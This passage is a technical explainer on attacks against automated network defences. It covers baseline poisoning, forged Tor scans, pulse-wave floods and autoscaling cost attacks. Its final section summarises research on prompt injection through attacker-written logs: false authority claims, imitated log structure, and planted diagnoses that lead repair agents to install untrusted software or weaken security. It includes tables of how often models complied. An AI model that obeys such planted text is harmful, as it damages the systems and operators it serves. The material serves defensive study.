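Suppose the online shop launches an app whose flows average 90 packets per second and 600 bytes per packet, the same as the hostile flow in the first worked example. An attacker who wants the detector to accept that hostile flow could send harmless traffic with the same averages. If the detector uses only these features, it cannot distinguish the attacker's harmless traffic from the app's, so it cannot learn from one and reject the other.

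If the app accounts for 1% of the network's 10 million daily flows, the detector could raise 100,000 false alarms a day unless it adapts, but adapting would also let the hostile flow through. Changing the learning rate can't solve this, because the two kinds of traffic are identical in everything the detector measures. Every protection that slows poisoning therefore leads to more false alarms when normal traffic changes.

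| Protection | What it costs when normal traffic changes |
|---|---|
| Longer memory | The baseline adapts more slowly, so false alarms last longer |
| Limit on each source | Large legitimate sources, such as an office behind one address, have too little influence |
| Robust statistics | A new service looks unusual until it makes up much of the traffic |
| Filtering unusual examples | The filter discards the new behaviour that the detector needs to learn |
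| Tests on trusted examples | Outdated examples can lead the operator to reject a correct update |
| Limit on each update | A sudden but legitimate change takes many updates to learn |
| Returning to an old baseline | False alarms that retraining had fixed come back |
| Pruning a backdoor | Clean data for the final training may no longer represent current traffic |

Information from outside the detector can help to distinguish legitimate changes in traffic from poisoning. A planned launch appears in the company's change records, and its traffic should come from customers who log in, buy things or use the app in other recognisable ways. Poisoning is more likely to come from sources with no such history. The attacker may also have to keep sending traffic to keep the baseline shifted, because harmless traffic pulls it back. None of these signs is conclusive, since hijacked customer devices have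 a genuine history and a new service also produces continuous traffic.

Defenders can examine a suspicious change in the baseline by retraining the model without the sources that contributed most to it. If the baseline returns to its old position, a small group of sources caused the change, and staff can investigate them. If it stays where it is, the change is more widespread, which makes drift more likely but does not rule out a large botnet.

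A separate baseline for the new app would keep its traffic from changing what the detector accepts elsewhere. But an attacker who supplies 1% of all traffic might supply half of the traffic to a small service, and could move that service's baseline by a full radius. Separate baselines therefore work best for services with enough traffic, or where only authenticated users can contribute training data.

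For planned changes such as a sale, operators can temporarily allow larger updates so that the detector adapts quickly. But attackers can also read the sale's announcement, and could time their poisoning to coincide with it. It is safer to keep the baseline from before the sale, learn a temporary one during it, and let the temporary baseline expire afterwards unless someone confirms that the change is permanent.

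## Turning DDoS defences against the people they protect

If a defence automatically blocks addresses, adds servers or reroutes traffic, an attacker can try to provoke the wrong response instead of avoiding detection or corrupting the baseline. That response then does most of the damage. Better detection is only a partial remedy, because a detector can, for example, correctly identify a network scan but misidentify who is running it.

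### The forged scans of October 2024

Tor is a network of volunteer-run servers, called relays, that hides who is communicating with whom. According to *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the Tor Project's own account, the first complaints came on 20 October 2024 and alleged that the directory authorities, the servers that maintain the list of relays, were scanning other networks for open ports.

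An attacker sent SYN packets to port 22, which administrators use for remote login, on networks around the world, and forged the addresses of Tor relays as their source. A SYN packet is a request to open a TCP connection, and the receiving machine replies to the source address with a SYN-ACK. The replies therefore went to Tor relays that had never tried to connect.

Those stray replies revealed that the source addresses were forged. In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, Bourdon described receiving a complaint and finding nothing in the relay's logs to support it. But all four of Bourdon's relay machines were receiving a trickle of replies from port 22 of unfamiliar computers. Another operator had eleven addresses at the hosting company Hetzner, and only the three that ran relays drew complaints. A third operator had blocked the complaining network on 30 October, yet received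 a complaint about traffic on 3 November.

Many of the complaints came from a company called WatchDogCyberDefense. It emailed the owner of any address that appeared to send a SYN packet to port 22 on its network, without checking whether the address was forged. Bourdon described this method in a plea to network operators, which Corallo (2024) quotes in a reply on their mailing list.

| Step | Who or what carried it out | Automated? |
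|---|---|---|
| Treating a SYN packet as an attack | The complaining company's sensors | Yes, by a simple rule |
| Sending a complaint to the address's owner | The complaining company | Yes |
| Forwarding the complaint to the relay's operator | Hosting companies | Unclear, and probably different at each company |
| Suspending the server or account | Some hosting companies | Unknown |

None of these accounts mentions machine learning. A learned detector would have been just as vulnerable, because the packets really were a scan and only the source address was false.

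The evidence in the complaints was thin. An administrator at MIT received one that listed three packets, and a relay operator received one that listed nine over two days. Hosting companies responded differently to the complaints. Hetzner told Bourdon that it usually takes no action on such reports, and one operator's relays at OVH stayed online after four complaints. IONOS locked the account of an operator who lost ten servers at once. That operator later conceded that other factors may have contributed, such as having 13 of the company's cheapest servers.

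The Tor Project says only a few relays went offline temporarily and that users noticed nothing. OCCRP's *Unknown Hackers Crashed the Darknet During the US Election* reports that some users lost access and that the attackers boasted of bringing Tor to a partial halt. The boast is weak evidence, but the Tor Project's "a few" may be too low. In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (gus, 2024), the thread announcing the end of the attack, operators mention losing about 20 servers at IONOS alone, and one points out that most operators are not on the list.

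The Tor community traced the source of the packets with help from the security company GreyNoise, and the source went offline on 7 November. WatchDogCyberDefense said it had started working on a way to identify forged addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network*. Relay operators still receive complaints about scans. Kujau (2026) received two through Hetzner, though nobody has established whether forged packets caused them.

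### Stopping forged packets and confirming senders

The best place to stop forgery is the network where the packets originate. A hosting company knows which addresses it has assigned to a customer, so it can drop outgoing packets that carry any other source address. Roger Dingledine, a co-founder of Tor, said in gus's thread that the attack needs only one hosting company that does not filter this way. Widespread filtering is more effective against floods, which need many machines or a lot of bandwidth, than against a trickle of forged scans. A filter also mainly protects networks other than the one that installs it, so potential victims cannot count on hosting companies to install one.

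A defender can require a completed TCP handshake before blaming an address. The defender's reply, the SYN-ACK, contains a 32-bit number that the sender has to acknowledge. A forger who never sees the reply has about one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing the number. Rapid7's *The Masked Synger Investigating a Traffic Phenomenon* (2020) studied an earlier wave of scans that appeared to use forged addresses, and none of the examined connections completed a handshake. A sensor that only listens cannot apply this test, because it never sends the SYN-ACK.

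The defence can still drop unconfirmed SYN packets during a flood. It just shouldn't put their source addresses on a blocklist.

Confirming a sender's address with a handshake has limits. UDP has no handshake, although some services that run over it have their own way to check a sender. In a reflection attack, blocking the misused servers may cut off a DNS server that customers need, so it is safer to block only the unwanted type of reply. A completed handshake also doesn't show how many people share the address, so blocking the address of one infected laptop can cut off a whole office.

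### How certain a defence should be before it blocks

Let p be the probability that a source is hostile. Blocking it is worthwhile if

p × harm of the attack > (1 − p) × harm of a wrong block

Suppose an online shop would lose $500 if it let an attack from one address continue, and $2,000 if it wrongly blocked an office where many customers share that address. If p is the probability that the traffic is an attack, the shop should block the address only if 500p exceeds 2,000(1 − p), which means p must exceed 80%. For an address that serves a single household, a wrong block might cost $20, and the threshold would fall to about 4%.

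An attacker can forge evidence to raise the defence's estimate of p, the probability that an address is hostile. Suppose 1% of addresses are hostile, half of these scan the shop on a given day, and 0.05% of harmless addresses appear to do so by accident. A hostile address is then 1,000 times as likely as a harmless one to show up as a scanner, and the odds that a scanning address is hostile are 1,000 to 99. If the attacker forges a scan from the office's address, the defence therefore estimates p at about 91% and blocks the office.

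If attackers forge 5% of harmless addresses, a scan is only about ten times more common from a hostile address than from a harmless one, and the true p falls to about 9%. A defence that doesn't account for the forgery still calculates 91%, although nothing about the office has changed. If someone forges nearly every address in a group, as may have happened with Tor relays, a scan from that group is almost no evidence about its owners. Requiring a completed handshake restores the original estimate because it excludes the forged scans.

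The rule also shows why a graded response helps. Suppose slowing the office's traffic would prevent $400 of the $500 loss and cost only $100 if the office were innocent. The shop should slow the traffic once p exceeds 20%, but block it only with much stronger evidence.

Blocks should also expire. A shorter block prevents less harm but may also cause less, so it doesn't necessarily lower the required p. It does let the defence re-examine the evidence sooner, and it limits the damage if nobody notices that a block was a mistake. Many systems lengthen the block each time an address offends again, which is reasonable only if the sender is confirmed for every offence. Otherwise an attacker who forges the address could turn a ten-minute block into a permanent one.

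### Pulses that exploit the delay

A defence needs time to measure traffic, decide what to do and act. Kuzmanovic and Knightly (2003), in *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks*, showed that an attacker can exploit such delays with short bursts of traffic. The bursts target TCP's own protection against congestion. When a sender loses several packets, it treats the link as overloaded and waits before trying again, for at least a second in their model. If another burst arrives when the sender retries, it has to wait again.

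For bursts T seconds apart, with T at least one second, their model gives the share of normal throughput that remains as

(T − 1) / T

Bursts every two seconds halve the throughput, and bursts every second leave almost none, because all affected senders keep retrying just as the next burst arrives. In an experiment across the internet, bursts of 100 milliseconds cut a victim's throughput from 9.8 to 1.2 megabits per second. The attack averaged about 0.9 megabits per second, so the victim lost over nine times as much traffic as the attacker sent.

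Kuzmanovic and Knightly also found that randomising the waiting time helped only slightly. They argue that the weakness is hard to remove because TCP needs long waits to recover from severe congestion. Their internet experiments were small, and an attacker today would face different TCP settings, but the same idea works against DDoS defences.

In a pulse-wave attack, the attacker sends repeated floods with pauses between them. APNIC's *ACC-Turbo mitigates pulse-wave DDoS attacks using programmable switches* (2022) explains that many defences detect a flood in the network but choose the countermeasure elsewhere, which takes seconds to minutes. By then the pulse may be over, and the next one can use a different attack method, so the process must start again. If the countermeasure redirects traffic, the route may switch back and forth with each pulse and disrupt customers.

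Some companies have an on-site filtering device that signals a larger cloud service when it can't handle an attack alone. Tom's Hardware's *Imperva Discovers 'Pulse Wave' DDoS Attacks* reports that a pulse of attack traffic can fill the link before the device sends that signal. The signal should therefore use a separate connection, or the cloud service should filter traffic all the time.

Kopp and Hohlfeld (2025), in *DDoS on Repeat*, measured how common these attacks are using about four months of 2023 traffic from a major internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another. They attributed 2,870 of 10,332 attacks, more than a quarter, to pulse waves. These pulses belonged to only 102 campaigns against 41 victims. The study covers only amplification attacks, so other kinds may follow a different pattern.

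The pulses lasted about two and a half minutes on average, with pauses of about 100 minutes between them. A defence that needs one minute to respond would stop more than half of an average pulse, but a ten-minute block would expire long before the next pulse. The defence can lift the block and remember the confirmed pattern, so it reacts faster when the pattern returns.

The study also complicates the argument that people are too slow to help. Cloudflare's finding that most attacks end within ten minutes doesn't show how many were pulses in a longer campaign. If many were, automatic filters still have to handle the first pulse, but an analyst has time to prepare for the later ones. Cloudflare also notes that even a short burst can cause application failures and unstable routes that take hours or days to fix, so a defence should keep measuring the service after the flood stops.

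### Why a fixed measuring window leaves a gap

Suppose a detector counts packets in fixed windows of 60 seconds and raises an alarm when the average exceeds 100,000 packets per second. An attacker sends 250,000 packets per second for 40 seconds, or 10 million packets in total. If the whole burst falls in one window, the average is about 167,000 packets per second and the detector raises an alarm. If the burst starts 20 seconds before the end of a window, that window and the next each receive 5 million packets. The average in both is about 83,000 packets per second, so the detector raises no alarm.

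| Attack burst | How the detector measures | Highest average | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds, within one window | Fixed windows of 60 seconds | 167,000 | Yes |
| 40 seconds, across two windows | Fixed windows of 60 seconds | 83,000 | No |
| 40 seconds, at any time | 60-second windows starting every 10 seconds | 167,000 | Yes |
| 5 seconds at 1 million packets per second | 60-second windows starting every 10 seconds | 83,000 | No |
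| 5 seconds at 1 million packets per second | 10-second windows starting every second | 500,000 | Yes |

Overlapping windows solve the problem with the 40-second burst. If each window lasts W seconds and a new one starts every s seconds, at least one window contains all of any burst of up to W − s seconds, which is 50 seconds in this example. With fixed windows, s equals W, so even a very short burst can be split between two windows.

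But a long window also averages away a short burst, wherever the burst starts. In the experiment with 100-millisecond bursts, even a one-second window would have shown a fairly low average. The detector therefore needs windows of several lengths. Harmless traffic varies more from second to second than from minute to minute, so if the operator used the same threshold for every length, a page loading many images at once might cause an alarm. Each length needs its own threshold, and the false alarms from all the windows combined have to stay within one limit.

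The number of pulse-wave campaigns Kopp and Hohlfeld found depended heavily on how they measured traffic. They would have found only 50 in their initial data, which used one-minute intervals and a fixed threshold. They found 102 after adding traffic from outside the original recordings, removing the threshold and shortening the intervals to 15 seconds. The study doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so the difference can't be attributed to shorter intervals alone.

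ACC-Turbo, described in an APNIC article by one of its developers, is a defence that needs no alarm threshold. It runs inside a network switch, groups similar packets and gives the most suspicious groups lower priority. It responds in under a second and drops packets only if the link is congested, so a mistake when traffic is light does no harm. During a flood, customers whose packets resemble the attack would still lose service.

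### Attacks that run up the bill

Cloud services often respond to higher demand by automatically renting more servers. This autoscaling can keep a site online during an attack, but the owner pays for the extra capacity. *DDoS Attack on Cloud Auto-scaling Mechanisms* (2023) describes the Yo-Yo attack, in which an attacker repeatedly sends bursts of traffic that make the service scale up, then stops until it scales down. Each burst arrives when the service has too few servers, so customers suffer too. The paper therefore challenges the belief that the damage is only financial.

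Suppose a one-minute burst of traffic makes an online shop add 20 servers, which it keeps for 15 minutes. If the attacker repeats the burst every 15 minutes, the shop pays for 20 extra servers all day, although the attacker sends traffic only one-fifteenth of the time. Removing the servers sooner saves money but leaves the shop less prepared for the next burst. *Kubernetes Autoscaling* adds that the attacker can direct the same machines at other targets between bursts.

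Services can also add to each other's load. *RetryGuard* (Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues, 2025) examines a service that scales quickly in front of a database that scales slowly. The service keeps repeating requests that the database has rejected, which adds to the overload. When the request rate was increased by 200% in a test on Amazon's cloud, the database needed nearly 20 minutes to adapt, and the cost of the service in front of it rose by up to 2,000% at the peak. Turning retries off eliminated the extra delays.

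These measurements come from ordinary surges in demand, not attacks, but Tavori and colleagues argue that a short flood could start the same process, which would continue after the flood ended. Their protection, RetryGuard, stops retries when the share of rejected requests stays high and allows them again when it falls. In a test with Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines, RetryGuard reduced the peak number of running copies from 616 to 209, while rejected requests fell from 5% to 4%. First attempts still go through, so RetryGuard doesn't shut out customers even if an attacker triggers it.

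Other protections are riskier. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) proposes reducing the maximum number of copies of a web server from five to one when a model detects an attack. This limits the bill, but it also lets anyone who can trigger a detection cut the service's maximum capacity by four fifths. The paper also proposes redirecting attack requests to decoy servers that don't scale, which is safer as long as the model can distinguish those requests from customers' requests.

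*SPARK* (2026) describes a system that adds servers only for traffic it scores as legitimate. A bot that passes as a customer can still run up costs, and a surge of real customers gets no extra servers if the system misjudges it. The developers plan to adjust the score's threshold to a learned baseline, which would also make the system vulnerable to poisoning.

In *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling*, Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead randomised the decision to scale, which makes it harder for an attacker to time bursts. In a proof of concept, this lowered charges with a negligible loss of requests. They also found that a more intense attack can do less financial damage relative to the effort. A cost attack may therefore be much smaller than an ordinary flood, so defenders should watch spending as well as traffic.

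*A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) lists rate limits, limits on running time, cost alerts and spending caps among the main protections. A cap protects the budget, but when spending reaches it, the owner has to pay more or let the service fail. *Cyber-Storms Come from Clouds* (2019) points out that turning autoscaling off has the same drawback, because the attack then causes an outage directly. An alert set well below the cap gives staff time to look for the cause before spending reaches the cap.

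### Overloading analysts and detectors

An attacker can also trigger so many alarms that nobody has time for the important ones. The SOC in the earlier example had 11,000 alarms a day to review, of which 990 were real. If an attacker triggers another 99,000 with harmless probes, the same staff can review only a tenth of the total. If they choose at random, they will find about 99 of the 990 real alarms.

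Corallo describes a similar problem at hosting companies, which receive more automated complaints than their staff can investigate. Corallo's solution is to discard reports from networks that don't answer follow-up questions. This keeps the inbox usable but risks missing a genuine report from a network that rarely replies.

In a SOC, software can combine similar alerts into a single item. If the attacker's 99,000 alerts fall into 50 groups, staff have only 50 more items to review. The attacker may then try to hide a real attack in one of the groups, so analysts should check a random sample from each. They should also handle alerts about the most valuable systems in a separate queue, which a flood of alerts about other systems can't fill.

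Software can become overloaded too, especially if some inputs take much longer to analyse than others. Suppose a detector spends 0.1 milliseconds on a quick check of every flow and 10 milliseconds on a detailed check of each doubtful one. If 5% of flows are doubtful, each flow takes 0.6 milliseconds on average, and one processor can handle about 1,670 per second. If an attacker makes every flow look doubtful, capacity falls to about 99 per second.

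Capping the time the detector spends on detailed checks prevents this collapse. If the cap is half its time, the detector can run 50 detailed checks per second and still make 5,000 quick ones. Limits for each source keep one sender from using all the time for detailed checks, though a botnet can spread the work over many addresses. Memory needs similar limits. In *(Self) Driving Under the Influence*, Meier, Holterbach and colleagues (2019) warn that defenders often size monitoring structures for average traffic, so an attacker who sends worst-case traffic can fill them and distort the measurements.

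### Failing open or failing closed

When time or memory runs out, the defence has to either let unchecked traffic through (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

| | Fails open | Fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary traffic | Customers notice nothing, but an intrusion may pass | Customers lose service |
| During a flood | The flood reaches the servers, which may collapse | Customers lose service, but the servers survive |
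| What an attacker gains by overloading the defence | A way past it | An outage |
| Where it fits best | Public pages and other low-risk services | Remote administration and other high-risk access |

The blocking rule also applies here. When a flow has no score, the best estimate of p is the overall share of hostile flows. If that share is one in ten thousand, blocking unchecked flows makes sense only when an attack would do at least 9,999 times as much harm as a wrong block. This is hardly ever true of a page view, but may be true of a command to a power station. During a flood, p may be 90%, but blocking every unchecked flow would still achieve the attacker's aim of shutting out all customers.

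If the model stops working, the best choice for most public services is to fall back on a simpler defence. The system can keep its last tested rules, apply fixed limits to traffic from each source and turn off features that use a lot of server resources. These measures will catch fewer attacks, but they prevent an attacker who disables the model from getting unrestricted access or causing a complete outage. The fallback has to run independently of the model. Otherwise one fault can disable both, even without an attacker, as Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 showed.

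### Misleading a network that adjusts itself

Automatic responses can go beyond blocking and scaling. *Why (and How) Networks Should Run Themselves* (2017) proposed networks that use data to manage their own performance and stop unwanted traffic. It also observed that researchers had tested most anomaly detectors only on recorded traffic, which cannot show how a network behaves when its decisions affect its later measurements.

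Meier and colleagues examined systems of this kind, including Blink, a research system that reroutes traffic when a path appears to have failed. For each group of destination addresses, Blink monitors a sample of flows (64, for example). If half of them start resending packets, it infers a failure and chooses another route. This is much faster than waiting for other networks to report the problem, but anyone who can send traffic can make it look as if packets are being lost.

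The sampling method helps the attacker. Blink replaces a monitored flow when the flow ends or goes quiet, so legitimate flows soon leave the sample, while hostile ones can stay active until the next full reset. If a share q of all flows is hostile and a legitimate flow stays for t_R seconds on average, the probability that a hostile flow occupies a given place after t seconds is

1 − (1 − q)^(t / t_R)

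Meier and colleagues used a q of 5.25% and a t_R of 8.37 seconds. They report that hostile flows take over half the sample after 172 seconds on average, and after about 200 seconds in a simulated network. The formula as printed gives about 108 seconds. All three times are well under the 8.5 minutes between resets, so the attack succeeds whichever is right. Attackers with about 5% of the traffic can therefore choose the route for all of it, possibly one they control.

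Pytheas, a system for improving video quality, has a similar weakness. It groups viewers by characteristics such as location and internet provider, then uses their reports to choose settings for the whole group. A botnet that joins the group and reports poor quality can make Pytheas lower the quality for everyone. PCC, which adjusts how fast a computer sends data, is harder to attack because the attacker must control part of the network path. The attacker can then drop selected packets to keep PCC's sending rate moving up and down by 5%. Doing this to many senders at once causes large swings in traffic at the destination.

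The systems are vulnerable because they rely on measurements that outsiders can influence. Neither Blink's rule nor these attacks depend on machine learning, but a learned model with the same inputs would have the same weakness.

For each system, Meier and colleagues suggest a check on whether the measurements make sense. Blink could compare the timing of the resent packets with the timing a real failure would produce, given the usual travel times on that path. Pytheas could treat a few dissatisfied viewers separately when the rest of the group has no problems. PCC could limit how far it varies its rate.

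The paper also proposes a supervisor outside the fast part of the system. The fast part would act within a permitted range, which the supervisor would adjust using a model of plausible network behaviour. Some decisions would go ahead without the supervisor, because waiting for it every time would remove the advantage of speed. The paper presents this as a research agenda and doesn't test it, but operators can apply the principle now by setting fixed limits on automatic actions.

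### Limits on automatic action

The most useful limit is a cap on how many legitimate users one decision may affect. This cap should count addresses that belonged to customers before the attack, because a cap on total traffic would fail during a flood, when the defence may need to block 90% of traffic. A shop that had 50,000 such addresses last week might let one decision block at most 500 of them. Twenty decisions could still block 10,000, so the shop also needs a cap on all active blocks combined. When the defence reaches either cap, it can slow further sources instead of blocking them and ask a person to decide.

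A protected list contains the systems that automatic rules may never block completely, such as a payment provider, essential DNS servers and the connections that staff use to repair the network. Attackers can forge the addresses of these systems too, so exempting them from every check would give attackers a way past the defence. The defence should therefore still limit the rate of traffic from protected addresses and, where possible, authenticate its source.

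Before a new rule takes effect, operators can run it without enforcement and record what it would have blocked. If the rule would have stopped people who went on to log in and buy something, it is too broad. During an attack there may be no time for a long trial, but the defence can first apply the rule to last week's recorded traffic. Neither trial shows what happens once attackers try to exploit the rule, so WatchDogCyberDefense's rule could have looked reasonable in a week when nobody was forging addresses.

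Human approval makes most sense for wide or lasting actions, such as blocking a whole country or a large internet provider. A flood can take a service down before anyone answers a request, so the defence should start with narrow, temporary measures while it waits for approval of a wider block. If nobody responds, the wider block should not take effect. Requests should show how many customers the block would affect, and they should be rare, because someone who receives hundreds a day will probably approve them without looking.

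Staff need a kill switch that stops automatic actions and removes existing blocks. It has to work over a separate connection, since a wrong block or a flood may cut off the normal one. An attacker may provoke wrong blocks to make staff turn the defence off, then send the real flood. Having a separate switch for each type of action reduces this risk, because staff can stop the faulty rule and leave the basic rate limits running.

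## Language models that read logs written by attackers

The SOC in the earlier example had 11,000 alarms to review each day, and about 10,000 of them were false. Some SOCs now give part of this work to large language models, which can read the records behind an alarm and explain what probably happened. But outsiders wrote some of the text in those records, and a model may follow instructions in that text instead of analysing it.

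### How SOCs use language models

A SOC has to decide whether to close each alert or escalate it for closer investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent, a language model that can use tools, makes this decision. The agent starts from one alert, searches the logs for related activity and searches again if questions remain. Then it closes or escalates the alert. A closed alert may never be reviewed again, so wrongly judging an alert harmless helps an attacker greatly.

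Models also summarise incidents. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, describes SOCs that use a model to look for shared causes in a month or more of closed incident tickets. Other SOCs use models to turn an analyst's question into a database query.

Some agents also repair systems. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. An alert, a ticket or a schedule starts the agent, which collects logs and measurements, names a probable cause and proposes a fix. A person or the agent then applies the fix.

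These agents make serious mistakes even when nobody manipulates them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Gemini 4, a current Google model, on alerts from a simulated company. The model cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack. At those rates, the SOC with 11,000 alarms would have about 1,650 left to review, which would take 27 hours instead of 183. The model would also wrongly close about 350 of the SOC's 990 correct alarms every day.

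Tsegai and colleagues found a similar weakness in five common agent designs, each of which missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts. The agents often closed an alert after a search returned nothing, even though one empty search doesn't rule out an attack.

### Why logs are a special case

A language model receives its instructions and the material it should analyse as one sequence of text. Operators can mark where the material begins, but nothing reliably stops the model from following instructions in the material. Much of the research on prompt injection concerns web pages and documents, where the attacker has to get the target to open the one containing the injected instructions.

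*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) explains why logs make it easier to manipulate a language model that reads them. Systems record hostile requests by design, so an attacker can get text into the logs just by sending a request, without an account or access to the logging system. A single request can carry both an attack and text that steers the model away from it.

Suppose someone probes the online shop with a malformed request. The server records the request's time, source address and size, which have no room for a message. It may also record the page address requested, the software name sent with the request and any username the sender tried, all of which can contain whole sentences. Error messages are especially useful to an attacker because well-designed software records the input that caused the error.

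Logs can also keep the original version of hostile text that other parts of a system sanitise. In one of Mandiant's tests, a customer's chatbot sanitised hostile code before showing it in a conversation. When the testers asked the chatbot to summarise the application log, it loaded the original code, which gave them access to other cloud resources. This was a conventional web attack rather than a prompt injection, but it also relied on a language model reading an attacker's text from a log.

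Designers have paid little attention to attacks on language models through the logs they read. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an agent that investigates intrusions, reports that none of the designers of the earlier systems it surveyed recognised that attackers write part of the log.

### Claims of authority and imitated structure

Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on three tasks: classifying log entries, summarising them and recommending a response. They combined these tasks with four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence, which made 48 conditions. Each condition used 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious, and they added the planted text to one field of each malicious entry.

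The planted text was a direct command to ignore the instructions, a false claim that someone in authority had approved the activity, an imitation of the log's own structure that ended in a false verdict, or an instruction made to look encoded. The simplest defence marked every field and told the model that the fields contained untrusted data. A second defence added a keyword filter to this marking, and a third instead added a fixed set of permitted answers. The table shows how often the two most successful kinds of planted text worked.

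| Task and planted text | No defence | Marking | Marking and filter | Marking and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
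| Response, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all four kinds and all tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Blunt commands never got a malicious entry classified as harmless, and they corrupted at most 15% of summaries. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that developers have trained models to resist such well-known phrases. Pasquini and colleagues similarly found that none of ten standard injection phrases worked against a repair agent. The agent identified the text as an attack in 53.6% of those runs, so a blunt command can make hostile activity more conspicuous.

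A false claim of authority doesn't look like an attack on the model, because it gives a reason for the verdict. A human analyst would also treat a scan as harmless if a colleague had approved it, but the model wrongly accepts the claim of approval from the party under investigation.

Summarising was the weakest task because the model must choose which facts to include and how certain to sound, while in classification it only picks a label. The undefended summaries corrupted by imitated structure left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. None explicitly called the activity harmless, so software that checks only for a "harmless" verdict would have missed them all.

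Part of the gap between the tasks comes from how the researchers counted. They counted a summary as corrupted if it played the attack down, but a classification only if its label was "harmless".

The average also makes the defences look better than they are, because it includes the text made to look encoded, which never worked. An attacker would choose whatever works best. With the most successful text for each task, average success is 68% without a defence, 43% with marking, 26% with the filter and 30% with fixed answers. Fixed answers have the lowest overall average, but they more than doubled the success of false authority in classification compared with marking alone. Planted text can still influence which of the permitted answers the model chooses.

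All these figures come from one older model, gpt-4o-mini, tested on synthetic logs and prewritten text. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that blunt commands would hide 92% of malicious entries from an undefended classifier, but in the test with gpt-4o-mini they hid none. If results from older models predicted gpt-4o-mini's behaviour that badly, results from gpt-4o-mini may be just as unreliable for newer models.

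### Planted explanations that steer repairs

Pasquini and colleagues studied agents that diagnose and repair faults. Their attacker causes errors in a public application and includes text that the application records. In that text, the attacker gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and suggests a harmful fix. The agent does the damage by applying the fix as part of its task, so the attacker doesn't need to tell it to abandon the task.

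The researchers tested two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three applications. The attacker wanted the agent to install software from an untrusted source, return to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. Across 180 trials, the agents proposed the attacker's repair 90% of the time on average. The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1. It was also lower, at 82%, for an application that recorded only web addresses, because encoding those addresses distorted the planted text.

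The applications had no faults of their own, so the planted cause was the only one to find. An agent investigating a real outage would have better evidence and might be harder to mislead.

Human reviewers may not catch these repairs, because the agents often added accurate details to the false explanation, such as the exact version of the installed web server. The attacker had not supplied these details, so a reviewer could easily take them as a sign of a careful diagnosis.

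Products that detect prompt injection didn't help much either. Of the three the researchers tried, two missed every planted text and the third missed 85%. None raised a false alarm.

### AIOpsShield: removing outside text by structure

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes all text from fields that outsiders can write, without trying to recognise which text is malicious. To find these fields, the defender sends requests with a unique, harmless marker to every input of the application before the agent goes into service, then searches the telemetry for the marker. A language model drafts a template for each kind of record, and software checks that the template separates those fields from the rest.

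When the agent later asks for a log, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of each untrusted field with a neutral placeholder, such as a numbered label for a username. The same contents always get the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors. Human investigators keep the original log.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. They also tested an agent without any attack, giving it 12 diagnosis and repair tasks three times each. It completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. This rules out a collapse in performance, but 36 runs are too few to rule out a moderate loss.

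The researchers did not design these attacks to get past AIOpsShield. An adaptive attacker would look for an input that the defender had missed, or for a record that matches no template. Pasquini and colleagues think a missed input is unlikely if the defender prepares thoroughly, since the defender can read the application's source code. They acknowledge that records without a regular structure may get through. Application updates can also add inputs, so the defender needs to repeat the preparation after each update. AIOpsShield doesn't cover text that reaches the agent by other routes, such as a compromised tool or software supplier.

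Replacing outside text with placeholders creates another problem in a SOC, where that text is often the evidence. An agent repairing a misconfigured port can usually do without the username in an error message. But the web address in a request may be the only sign of an attempt to break into a database, and a placeholder would hide it. Pasquini and colleagues argue that their attack also works against SOCs run by AI, but they tested neither the attack nor the defence in one.

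One compromise is to let conventional software inspect the raw field and give the model only its findings, for example that the address has 900 characters and matches a known attack signature. The model could then miss attacks that no signature covers, so a SOC would have to measure how often this happens before relying on this design.

### Results for newer models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared eight models as agents that investigate faults in cloud services. The agents could run commands, which the test software intercepted. Shah planted 32 texts in logs and error reports and tried each one five times per model. The table shows how often the models ran the planted command, how often they ran any dangerous command, and what they did when the logs contained no planted text.

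| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it when told only to report | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
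| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the trials with planted text and in none of the trials with harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often with planted text as without it. Much of the risk with Opus therefore comes from giving the agent such powerful tools.

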